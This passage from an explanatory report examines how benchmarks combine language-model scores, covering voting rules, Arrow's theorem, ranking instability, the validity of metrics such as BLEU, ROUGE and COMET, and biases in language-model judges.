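| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat, head to head | B |

A wins under plurality voting even though it loses to every other model head to head. It is best on two tasks and worst on the other three. A may suit someone who wants a specialist, but it is a poor choice for best general model.

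Rofin and colleagues applied the rules to the leaderboards of GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems). The next table shows how many of the top seven and bottom seven systems each rule shares with the ranking by mean score. It leaves out Threshold and Baldwin, which the researchers used only to pick winners, and the Condorcet rule, which doesn't produce a full ranking.

| Rule | GLUE, top 7 | GLUE, bottom 7 | SuperGLUE, top 7 | SuperGLUE, bottom 7 |
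|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dowdall | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Copeland | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Minimax | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Plurality | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The rules mostly place the same systems near the top as the mean does. Minimax and plurality give different rankings at the bottom because they hardly distinguish between the weaker systems. Under plurality, for example, every system that never comes first on a task scores zero.

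Rofin and colleagues also report low correlations between the full rankings, including a Kendall's τ of 0.41 between Borda and the mean on GLUE. This is hard to reconcile with the overlaps, because two rankings of 30 systems that share their top seven and bottom seven should have a τ of about 0.63 even if the order within the top, middle and bottom groups is random. Colombo and colleagues found a τ of 0.92 for the same two methods on a GLUE leaderboard with 105 systems. The overlaps are probably the better guide to how much the rules disagree.

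The choice of rule matters most for the human baseline, the score of people who did the same tasks. It is 15th on GLUE by mean score but second under Dowdall and joint first under plurality, because people were the best on some tasks and did relatively badly on others. On SuperGLUE, whether an AI system ranks above people depends on the rule. A system called ERNIE is first by mean score, but people are first under Copeland, Dowdall and plurality, and tie with ERNIE under Minimax. There is no Condorcet winner if all tasks have equal weight.

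### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based on rankings can have all of a short list of desirable properties. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks. Given at least three models and three tasks, no rule for combining rankings into an overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

1. No single task decides the overall order regardless of the other tasks.
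2. If every task ranks model X above model Y, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task ranks X against Y, and not on any other model.
4. The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

The Borda count and mean win rate fail the third condition. Deciding each pair of models by majority vote meets it, but the results may form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so there is no overall ranking. The theorem rules out a way of combining rankings that would avoid both problems.

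Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the plain mean, which uses scores instead of rankings. Adding a model to the table leaves every other model's mean unchanged. But this stability comes from using the gaps between scores, which are only as trustworthy as the metrics' units.

Zhang and Hardt show how the third condition fails with an example in which nine tasks each rank three models. They then add a fourth model, without changing how any task ranks the first three.

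| Number of tasks | Order of models 1 to 3 | Order with model 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, model 1 has 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 wins over other models, model 2 has 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10, and model 3 has 7. Zhang and Hardt divide these by 27, the number of tasks times the number of models, so models 1 and 2 tie at 10/27 and model 3 gets 7/27. Dividing by 18, the number of comparisons each model takes part in, would give the same order.

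Adding model 4 to the table breaks the tie, because model 2 then has 19 wins and model 1 has 16. Zhang and Hardt print 17/36 for model 1, but a recount gives 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 16, or 16/36. The recount matches the required total, since nine tasks with six pairs of models each must give 54 wins, and 16 + 19 + 9 + 10 = 54. The error doesn't affect the order.

Model 4 is worse than model 2 on all nine tasks, so it should be irrelevant to a choice between models 1 and 2. It still helps model 2 in the combined ranking, because model 1 beats it on only six tasks. A developer could exploit this by submitting a slightly weaker version of their own model.

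Majority voting can't rank these models because the results form a cycle. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt then measured how unstable real benchmarks are. They rated the diversity of each benchmark's tasks on a scale from 0, where all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, where the rankings vary as much as random ones.

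Among benchmarks that average scores, the more diverse ones tended to have a larger share of model pairs change order under a worst-case rescaling of the tasks (correlation 0.96). Diversity was only 0.16 for GLUE and 0.13 for SuperGLUE, but 0.82 for OpenLLM.

They also tested 11 benchmarks that use win rates. For each one, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the group of weaker models that would most disturb the order of that top fifth if added. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.61. They suggest that this was lower than the correlation for averages partly because some models had missing scores, which they had to estimate. When they measured instability by the largest move of any one model, the correlations were 0.77 for averages and 0.50 for win rates.

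In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, some model in the top fifth could move at least half of the greatest possible distance. This can be a small move. Seven of the 11 benchmarks have only 26 models, so the top fifth is about five models, and half of the greatest distance is two places.

Zhang and Hardt deliberately searched for these worst cases, whereas Rofin and colleagues tested random additions. They started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an added system changed the order of the first two. On GLUE this happened 8.0 times on average with the Borda count, 2.8 times with Copeland, and never with the mean. Instability is common under the Borda count even when nobody is trying to cause it, but much less common under some other rank-based rules.

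### When majority voting works

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that the fourth condition in Arrow's theorem is too strict, because a benchmark's rule needs to work only for the combinations of rankings that occur in practice, and some of these cause no trouble.

They first confirm that the problems are real, using published results for 23 models on MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects. The voters here are metrics instead of tasks. In each subject, one metric ranks the models by accuracy, another by response time and another by the length of their output, with shorter being better. These are the results of three models in formal logic:

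| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (40%) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two metrics to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. The last result shows how a vote among metrics can lose information by ignoring the size of the differences. GPT-3.5 wins because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter, although its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower.

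Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if there was a cycle among any three models on any three of six metrics, so there were many chances to find one. They also took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ordered them by average rank on accuracy, time and length, and added one more model. In 44 subjects, they found a model whose addition changed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15.

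They then describe three conditions, each of which guarantees that majority voting produces no cycles. The first two also require an odd number of metrics.

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can stand in a line, for instance from small to large, so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models contains a group that every metric puts entirely above or entirely below the rest.
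- **Near-agreement.** The rankings from any two metrics differ on at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. The metrics were response time, output length and four versions of accuracy that differ in how strictly they match answers. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the combinations, group separability for 34.7% and near-agreement for 13.2%. At least one of the three held for 46.5%.

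The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so majority voting works more often than these figures suggest. Across all combinations and subjects, it gave a ranking without cycles in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. But most of the combinations had only three to five models, while leaderboards often have dozens. With nine models, the rate was 80% for three metrics and 58% for four.

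Majority voting also worked best when the metrics measured similar things. It never produced a cycle with three versions of accuracy, but it did in 19% of cases with one version of accuracy plus time and length. This fits Zhang and Hardt's finding that variety makes a combined ranking less stable. A benchmark with translation, summarisation and dialogue is probably more like the second case, though Gordienko and colleagues didn't test one.

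The conditions prevent cycles, but the ranking can still be a bad guide because majority voting ignores the size of the differences between models. Gordienko and colleagues give the subject of human ageing as an example of the first condition. Majority voting puts the June 2023 version of GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 last. Yet the November version has the highest accuracy, 85.7%, and GPT-3.5 has the lowest, 76.2%. GPT-3.5 finishes ahead of the November version because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are about a hundredth of a byte shorter on average.

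For benchmarks that fail all three conditions, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking directly whether majority voting gives a complete ranking. If it doesn't, there may still be a Condorcet winner. If there isn't one, they suggest reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, and letting users choose from that group based on their priorities.

They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine-learning tests, where seven methods had results for accuracy, training time and testing time. Only four datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 had a complete majority ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a shortlist of fewer than seven methods. A shortlist is less satisfying than a single winner, but it is less misleading than a ranking that depends on how someone chose to break a cycle.

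### Why HELM used win rates, and what it did later

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has used both approaches in HELM, its framework for testing language models. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced a version whose tests included law questions, mathematics problems and translation into English, with metrics including exact match, F1 and BLEU. They considered a plain average but called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically", and chose mean win rate because its meaning doesn't depend on the metrics' units.

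Liang and colleagues also acknowledged that a mean win rate means little unless you know which models were compared. A win rate of 70% against weak models may be less impressive than 50% against strong ones. As better models join a leaderboard, the win rates of older ones fall even though their outputs haven't changed, so win rates can't show progress over time.

By December 2025, when Stanford CRFM released HELM Arabic with the company Arabic.AI, it was reporting mean scores. This removes the drawback that Liang and colleagues had named, because adding other models to the table won't change the mean score of 0.786 for Qwen3 235B, the best model with publicly available weights. The original objection to averaging is also weaker for HELM Arabic, because most of its seven benchmarks are exam or multiple-choice questions, although one uses a model to grade free-form answers.

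Arabic.AI's LLM-X comes first on HELM Arabic whether the benchmarks are combined by averaging scores or by voting. It had the highest mean score and the best score on six of the seven benchmarks, so it would also beat every other model head to head if each benchmark counted as one vote.

HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Its two methods, the mean and the win rate, suit different benchmarks. A mean is easier to defend when nearly every task measures the share of correct answers. A benchmark that mixes BLEU, ROUGE and F1 has the problem that led Liang and colleagues to use win rates. Its designers could publish both numbers to show which models change rank.

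## Do the metrics in the average measure the quality of the text?

Errors in a metric carry over into both means and win rates. If ROUGE gives the worse of two summaries a higher score, that summary gets undeserved points in the mean and an undeserved win in the win rate. Metric validity is the degree to which a metric's scores reflect the quality it is taken to measure. Researchers usually assess it by comparing the scores with people's ratings of the same texts.

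### Whole systems and single texts

WMT, the translation conference that produces AutoRank, also runs a competition for the metrics themselves. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe the 2025 edition. For most of the 16 language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). The organisers compared each metric with these scores in two ways:

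- **System level.** Given two translation systems, does the metric favour the same one as the annotators? The organisers count agreement over all pairs of systems and adjust it for how certain each difference is.
- **Single texts.** Given two translations of the same text, does the metric agree with the annotator about which is better, or that they are equally good?

BLEU's agreement was 77% for systems and 54% for single texts. Guessing gets about 50% for systems and less for single texts, because some pairs are ties. One test metric used only the source text, so it gave every translation of that text the same score. It was right 19% of the time, which suggests that annotators gave equal scores to about 19% of pairs. Picking a winner at random would therefore be right about 40% of the time for single texts.

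A metric can compare systems much more accurately than single texts because random errors partly cancel in an average. Suppose system A's translations are all slightly better than system B's, and the metric's error in comparing two translations has a standard deviation ten times as large as A's advantage. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the metric will score A's translation of a single text higher 54% of the time. Averaging over 100 texts makes the standard deviation a tenth as large, so the metric scores A higher 84% of the time. With 400 texts, this rises to 98%.

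Averaging over many texts only reduces errors that vary from text to text. If the metric marks B down in every text for using unusual but correct words, averaging over 400 texts won't remove that error.

Some of the disagreement between metrics and people on single texts arises because people's ratings vary. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. Translation experts then revised the scores, and the team used the average of the revised scores as the standard. On average, the annotators agreed with this standard about which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time, even though it was built from their own scores. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that the errors marked by pairs of annotators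 overlapped by 59%, and that scores were more stable when averaged over three annotators. Low agreement with human ratings on single texts is therefore weak evidence against a metric unless those ratings are reliable.

### Translation

Translation has the most detailed recent evidence. This table gives results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions. The 2026 figures cover eight translation directions and come from the organisers' findings, as quoted in Tencent's report.

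| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Single texts, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Single texts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| chrF | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| COMET-22 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.85 | 0.49 | | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | | | 0.92 | 0.74 |

(The single-text columns aren't comparable. The 2025 column is the share of pairs judged correctly, while the 2026 column is the correlation between differences in metric scores and differences in human scores.)

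In 2025, the best language-model judges led in ranking systems but did worse than chrF on single texts. On single texts, GPT-4.1 did no better than a test metric that used neither the source nor the reference. Lavie and colleagues call for further analysis of this result. One possible reason is that a judge may give many translations the same round score, which the 2025 measure counts as a tie. By 2026, the strongest judges led at both levels, though the change of measure may have helped. Their lead in ranking systems was small, at 0.92 against 0.89 for chrF.

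COMET-22's poor result in 2025 is surprising, since researchers designed it to predict human ratings. Lavie and colleagues suspected that some developers had trained their translation systems to score well on COMET or related metrics. When they kept only systems that were very unlikely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, level with BLEU. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. A system can also gain an advantage without such training by producing several translations and submitting the one a metric scores highest. Kocmi and colleagues warned that this might bias their preliminary 2025 ranking.

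A bad reference can also make an overlap metric's scores misleading. When annotators scored the 2025 reference translations without special treatment, the references ranked between 9th and 11th out of 19 for English to Russian, and between 11th and 13th out of 19 for English to Chinese. In those language pairs, a system would get a BLEU score of 100 by copying a translation that annotators ranked below several machine translation systems. BLEU's agreement with the annotators was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with very good ones, while GPT-4.1's agreement with them was only 0.03 lower. The references probably don't explain the whole difference, because the languages also differ in other ways.

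Metrics also missed some severe failures. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify translations that an annotator had scored below 10. For Serbian, the F1 was 86% for a second annotator, 74% for GPT-4.1 and 18% for BLEU.

How well a metric agrees with people varies with the language and the systems. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), MetricX and COMET agreed best with people, even though neither had been trained on Esperanto ratings. BLEU was close to random for Spanish to Esperanto and moderately good for Esperanto to Spanish. WMT (2026) also replaced references that professionals translated from scratch with edited or synthetic machine translations, so part of the change in overlap metrics between 2025 and 2026 may come from the references.

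A small gap in a metric may not reflect a difference that people would notice. Lavie and colleagues estimate that when two systems differ by 3.0 BLEU, there is an 80% chance that annotators' scores also differ significantly in the same direction. In BanglaNLG, the best and worst models are only 2.9 BLEU apart in translation, averaged over both directions. WMT25 didn't include Bangla, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the translation column is weak evidence of which of the six models is better.

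### Summarisation

SummEval, published in 2021, is a standard test for summarisation metrics. Experts rated 1,600 summaries, written by 16 models for the same 100 news articles, on correctness, relevance, coherence and fluency. In *BEAMetrics*, Scialom and Hill (2021) used these ratings and ten other sets to compare metrics across tasks. They calculated the Pearson correlation between metric scores and human ratings. This correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

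With one reference per summary, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.33 with relevance, 0.19 with coherence, 0.18 with correctness and 0.14 with fluency. BERTScore had a higher correlation with coherence, at 0.31, but a lower one with correctness, at 0.12. A simple count, the share of a summary's three-word runs that did not appear in the article, had a stronger correlation with correctness than either metric, at −0.35. Summaries that copied more tended to be more accurate, possibly because models of that time often made mistakes when they rephrased the article.

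Newer models have made it easier to see that ROUGE can score a good summary below a worse one that is closer in style to the references. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with models trained specifically for summarisation. People preferred GPT-3's news summaries, but ROUGE ranked them lower. A model trained on thousands of reference summaries learns their length, style and typical wording, all of which help its ROUGE score, whereas GPT-3 had only a prompt to follow.

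A penalty for style is a more serious problem for a benchmark than the low correlations on single summaries, because it affects the whole task score, whereas random errors would shrink when averaged over a test set of thousands.

Yang and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that ROUGE and BERTScore still dominate automatic evaluation of summaries.

### Question answering

Even when a question has one right answer, that answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the question is when the Titanic sank and the reference is "15 April 1912". If a model replies "The ship sank on 15 April 1912", it scores 0 on exact match and 67 on token F1, because the extra words lower precision. The wrong answer "15 April 1911" gets the same two scores, so neither metric distinguishes the correct answer from the wrong one.

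A model trained on a dataset usually learns the length and form of the dataset's answers, whereas a general assistant may answer in a full sentence. Exact match therefore partly measures whether a model follows the format. This matters less in BanglaNLG, where all six models were trained on the tasks, than in a comparison between trained models and assistants that see only a prompt.

For open questions, Scialom and Hill used ratings from a 2020 competition in which people judged 9,000 answers from five systems. When answers rated "definitely" or "plausibly" correct were counted as correct, the correlation with human judgments was 0.36 for ROUGE-1, 0.12 for BERTScore and 0.11 for BLEU. BERTScore's low correlation is understandable, because a wrong date or name can have an embedding similar to that of the right one.

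Some questions also have several correct answers with different meanings. Scialom and Hill give the example of asking what the animal in a photograph is known for. A single reference covers only one of these answers.

Newer question-answering papers increasingly use a language model to judge whether an answer is correct, which deals with the format problem. But Yang and colleagues report that human evaluation has dropped sharply in this area, and much of the work still relies on string matching.

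### Dialogue and the fixed sentence

The best-known result for dialogue is from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), which compared BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and some early embedding metrics with people's ratings of replies. The correlations were very weak for Twitter conversations and close to zero for technical support conversations.

That study is ten years old and looked at much weaker dialogue models. Yet BLEU was still the most common automatic metric for dialogue in the papers that Yang and colleagues analysed up to 2025. BLEU doesn't measure how engaging or how appropriate a reply is, which were the most distinctive criteria in human evaluations of dialogue.

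In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) showed the problem by searching a dataset's training sentences for the one that would get the highest BLEU score if a model gave it as the output for every test input. For a dataset of everyday conversations, that sentence was "Where do you want to go?"

| Output | BLEU-1 | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Mean of the last three |
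|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question every time | 36.5 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 13.0 |
| A baseline dialogue model | | 4.5 | 9.7 | 29.3 | 14.5 |
| The best model at the time | 45.8 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.7 |

On METEOR, the fixed question beat the baseline and nearly matched the best model. It came last on the average of the metrics, but only 1.5 points behind a model that responded to what people wrote. On a set of videos, the caption "A man is playing" got a BLEU score of 30.6, against 47.9 for the best system.

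The experiment makes the metrics look somewhat worse than they would in normal use. Caglayan and colleagues chose each sentence using the test set, which a developer couldn't legitimately do. Each conversation had five references and each video had up to 41, so a common phrase had many chances to match. The experiment covered only captioning and dialogue, and one sentence is unlikely to do as well in translation, where the output depends much more on the input.

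Other metrics can detect this failure. The fixed video caption scored 0.15 on CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives more weight to rare words, while the best system scored 0.78. Distinct-1 would be almost zero for a model that repeats one sentence. But an average can hide such low scores. In GLGE, ProphetNet-large's two Distinct scores on PersonaChat are 1.3 and 7.5 after the multiplication by 100. If both fell to zero and nothing else changed, its PersonaChat score would fall by only (1.3 + 7.5) / 4 = 2.2 points, and its overall score by less than 0.3.

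### The same metric on different tasks

BEAMetrics shows how much a metric's validity depends on the task. These are correlations with human ratings of correctness, using one reference per output.

| Task and dataset | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing structured data (WebNLG) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Simplifying sentences (ASSET) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
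| Captioning photographs (Flickr8k) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summarisation (REALSumm) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Summarisation (SummEval) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Open question answering | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Questions about images | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Translation (WMT 2019) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Scialom and Hill conclude that metrics do worse on tasks that have many possible answers or need general knowledge. They also find a larger drop for learned metrics, which do worse than the word-matching metrics in summarisation and question answering. BLEURT, for example, is the best of the four metrics at evaluating descriptions of data but is worse than ROUGE-1 on both summarisation datasets.

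But the task isn't the only cause. The two summarisation rows differ from each other by more than many of the tasks do, and translation has some of the lowest correlations even though its range of good answers is fairly narrow. A high correlation is also easier to get when the rated texts range from terrible to excellent than when they are all similar in quality. The correlations are a reason to be cautious about carrying a metric over from one task to another, but they don't rank the tasks precisely.

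More references would help some metrics, but most modern datasets supply only one. BLEU's correlation for photographs rises from 0.32 to 0.52 when the metric uses all the available references instead of one.

Differences in validity give the tasks another set of hidden weights. Suppose designers convert each task's scores to z-scores, so that every task has the same spread. If a metric's correlation with quality is r, the converted score can be written as

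z = r × quality + √(1 − r²) × error

where quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated. An improvement of one standard deviation in quality raises the score by r. With the ROUGE-1 figures above, the same real improvement would raise the average almost four times as much in describing data (0.70) as in SummEval-style summarisation (0.18). The remaining influence of the summarisation task comes mostly from error. These correlations are for single outputs, so the effect on task scores, which average many outputs, should be smaller. It won't disappear if the errors repeat.

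### What averaging does to metric error

It may seem that combining several imperfect metrics should give a better measure than any one of them. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. Write model m's score on task t as

s(m, t) = q(m, t) + b(m, t) + e(m, t)

Here q is the score that the quality of its output deserves, b is bias, meaning an error that would recur with new test items, and e is noise, which would change with new test items. (This assumes that a point of q is worth the same on every task, which the plain mean assumes anyway.) For two models A and B, A's lead in the overall score is

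average lead in q + average lead in b + average lead in e

Suppose the noise in A's lead is independent between tasks and has a standard deviation of σ on each task. The noise in the average lead over T tasks then has a standard deviation of σ / √T, which is 41% of σ with six tasks and 20% with 24.

Bias can also cancel if A benefits on some tasks and B on others. To see when it doesn't, split A's advantage from bias on each task into a part c, which is the same on every task, and a part u(t), which varies independently and averages zero:

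b(A, t) − b(B, t) = c + u(t)

Averaging over more tasks shrinks the contribution of the u(t), just as it shrinks noise, but it doesn't reduce c, the bias the metrics share. The average therefore becomes a more precise estimate of a value that is still off by c.

Errors on different tasks may also be only partly shared. If each task's lead has an error with standard deviation v, and the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, then the error in the average has a standard deviation of

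v × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / T)

If the typical error on one task is 2 points, the formula gives these results:

| Number of tasks | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

In the right-hand column, going from six tasks to 100 barely helps. No number of tasks can bring the error below 1.1.

A metric's bias distorts comparisons between models only if it favours some models over others, since a bias that affects every model equally cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. BLEU, ROUGE and token F1 probably share a bias that favours some models, because they all give higher scores to text that matches the wording of the reference. A model that tends to paraphrase could therefore lose points in translation, summarisation and question answering.

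Caglayan and colleagues provide evidence that such a bias can affect several metrics at once. They compared human captions and a model's captions for photographs against captions written by other people. The model's captions scored 30.3 on BLEU, and the human captions scored 19.5. The model also scored higher on METEOR, ROUGE-L, CIDEr and BERTScore, so it would still have come out ahead if all five metrics were averaged. People describe a picture in varied ways, while a model can learn to use the most common wording. In another test, replacing every "a" in the captions with a meaningless marker lowered BLEU from 20.0 to 9.2. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered it only to 13.6, although this must have removed more of the meaning.

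BanglaNLG uses an overlap metric for every task, so averaging does little to reduce any bias those metrics share. mT5 beats mBART-50 for second place by 0.25 points. A shared bias of 0.25 points per task towards mT5's wording would account for the whole lead. Independent noise could also produce it. If the lead on each task had a standard deviation of 1 point, mT5 would lead by at least this much 27% of the time even if the two models were equally good. BanglaT5 leads mT5 by about 3.8 points, which would take a much larger shared bias to explain.

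Averaging metrics offers protection when they fail in different ways. Researchers often can't tell whether their metrics do, because they rarely say what each one is for. Yang and colleagues had annotators read 50 papers and found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric included the quality it was supposed to measure. Only 6% of the papers gave this information for every metric. They also found that researchers used BLEU and ROUGE in all four main tasks, usually alongside newer metrics.

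### Do language-model judges solve the problem?

A language-model judge can rate a translation, a summary and a reply on the same scale from 0 to 100. It can give a high score to an answer worded differently from the reference, or work without a reference. This seems to remove both the mixture of units and the bias toward the reference's wording.

Automatic judges have improved quickly at evaluating translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that in the 2025 WMT task, the best automatic raters scored only 9% to 13% at marking the exact location of errors, compared with 47% for people. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a judge, ORBIT, that marks errors about as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. In Tencent's comparison with ten annotators, its judge agreed with the expert standard on 59.9% of pairs, a higher rate than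 seven of the annotators achieved. On this evidence, a good judge is a better choice than BLEU for comparing translations, and can be better than a single human rater.

The evidence is less encouraging for particular qualities. Yang and colleagues gathered results from 70 text-generation papers that compared judges with people. The typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with large differences between papers. Judges also failed to match people on whether a text was useful for its task. Of the 679 papers that used judges, only 254 explicitly checked them against people. Those checks focused on overall quality and correctness, so a good result there may give false confidence about other qualities.

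A one-point difference can also mean different things on metrics that share a scale. Lavie and colleagues used the same prompt to have 12 language models score text from 0 to 100. They then estimated how large a gap in each model's scores had to be for an 80% chance that annotators also saw a significant difference.

| Judge | Gap needed, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4 | 3.7 |
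| Command A | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4 |

A one-point difference in Command A's scores means about as much as a two-point difference in GPT-4.1's, although both models answer the same question about the same translations. A single judge's scale could also vary between tasks. If it spreads its translation scores between 40 and 95 but gives nearly every dialogue reply between 80 and 90, a plain mean will again depend mostly on translation. Designers would need human ratings from each task to know whether a ten-point difference means the same thing in both.

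Judges may also prefer certain kinds of text. FACET, a judge entered in the 2026 competition, appeared to rate edited machine translations above translations that people had written from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) offers two possible explanations: the edited versions may have been more polished, or a judge without a reference may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source. The paper leaves the question open because no human ratings were available. The second explanation would mean a bias toward the source, similar to the old bias toward the reference's wording.

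Changing the judge can also change the winner. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's main score is the mean of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. The team averaged results from four translation benchmarks, and also published scores from a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. These are the top four models by the main score, all of them in the mode where they reason before answering:

| Model | DeepSeek and Qwen as judges | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
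|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first by two points when it is one of the judges and last of these four when it isn't. This is consistent with self-preference but doesn't prove it. The two scores also use different prompts and criteria, and when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash translates without reasoning first, it ranks behind several rivals on the main score. Determining which ranking is right would require human ratings of the same translations.

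Consistent scores don't show that a metric measures quality either. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores from Tencent's judges averaged 3.3 points for a translation, compared with 15.6 between the ten human annotators. But the ten runs used the same judges, so any preference those judges have would affect every run. Ten people have different preferences, which partly cancel when their scores are averaged. In the formula above, running a judge again reduces e but leaves b unchanged.

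Using a single judge for a whole benchmark can therefore make shared bias worse. If it gives higher scores to, say, long answers or text in its own style, the same models may benefit in translation, summarisation, question answering and dialogue, and adding tasks will not reduce c. Using judges from different developers partly solves this, as long as they don't all share the same biases. Yang and colleagues recommend checking a judge against people separately for each quality it is meant to measure. For an overall score, designers would also have to do this on every task, with outputs from different model families, to see whether the judge's errors keep favouring the same models.

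## What is an overall score good for?

Mixed units and biased metrics make small differences between averages hard to interpret, but many practical questions don't depend on small differences. Someone with forty candidate models may only want to drop the weakest thirty. A developer may want to know whether the newest version of a model has got worse. An overall score can answer such questions if the gap between the models is larger than the sampling error and remains under reasonable changes to the weights.

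### A model that is ahead on every task

If model A scores at least as high as model B on every task and higher on at least one, A gets a higher overall score under any formula that goes up whenever one task score goes up and the others stay the same. This is the easiest case because ranking the two models needs no assumption about what a point on each task is worth.

To prove this, start with B's scores and replace them with A's, one task at a time:

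F(B's scores) ≤ F(task 1 replaced) ≤ F(tasks 1 and 2 replaced) ≤ … ≤ F(A's scores)

Replacing B's scores with A's one at a time never lowers a score, so it never lowers F. At least one replacement raises a score, and that raises F. So F is higher for A than for B, and if the same is true of A and every other model, A ranks first.

The proof covers the plain mean, any weighted mean with positive weights, and the geometric mean of positive scores. It doesn't matter how large a gain must be to offset a loss, because A never scores below B. The Borda count also ranks A above B, since A beats every model that B beats on each task and also beats B on at least one task. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, can leave the two tied.

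In BanglaNLG, this argument covers only BanglaT5's lead over four of its rivals. The order of the other 11 pairs of models depends on the weights. (The guarantee is about scores, so it offers no protection against a bias that the metrics share.)

### How far the weights have to move

When each of two models is ahead somewhere, the safety of a lead can be measured by how much the weights must change to reverse it. Let d be A's lead on one task and m its average lead on the others. If that task has weight w and the others share the rest equally, A's overall lead is

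w × d + (1 − w) × m

This is zero when w = m / (m − d). If d and m have the same sign, no weight on that task can reverse the order.

BanglaT5 scores 1.00 point lower than XLM-ProphetNet on dialogue but averages 6.07 points higher on the other five tasks. mT5 scores 6.00 points higher than mBART-50 on question answering but averages 0.90 points lower on the other tasks.

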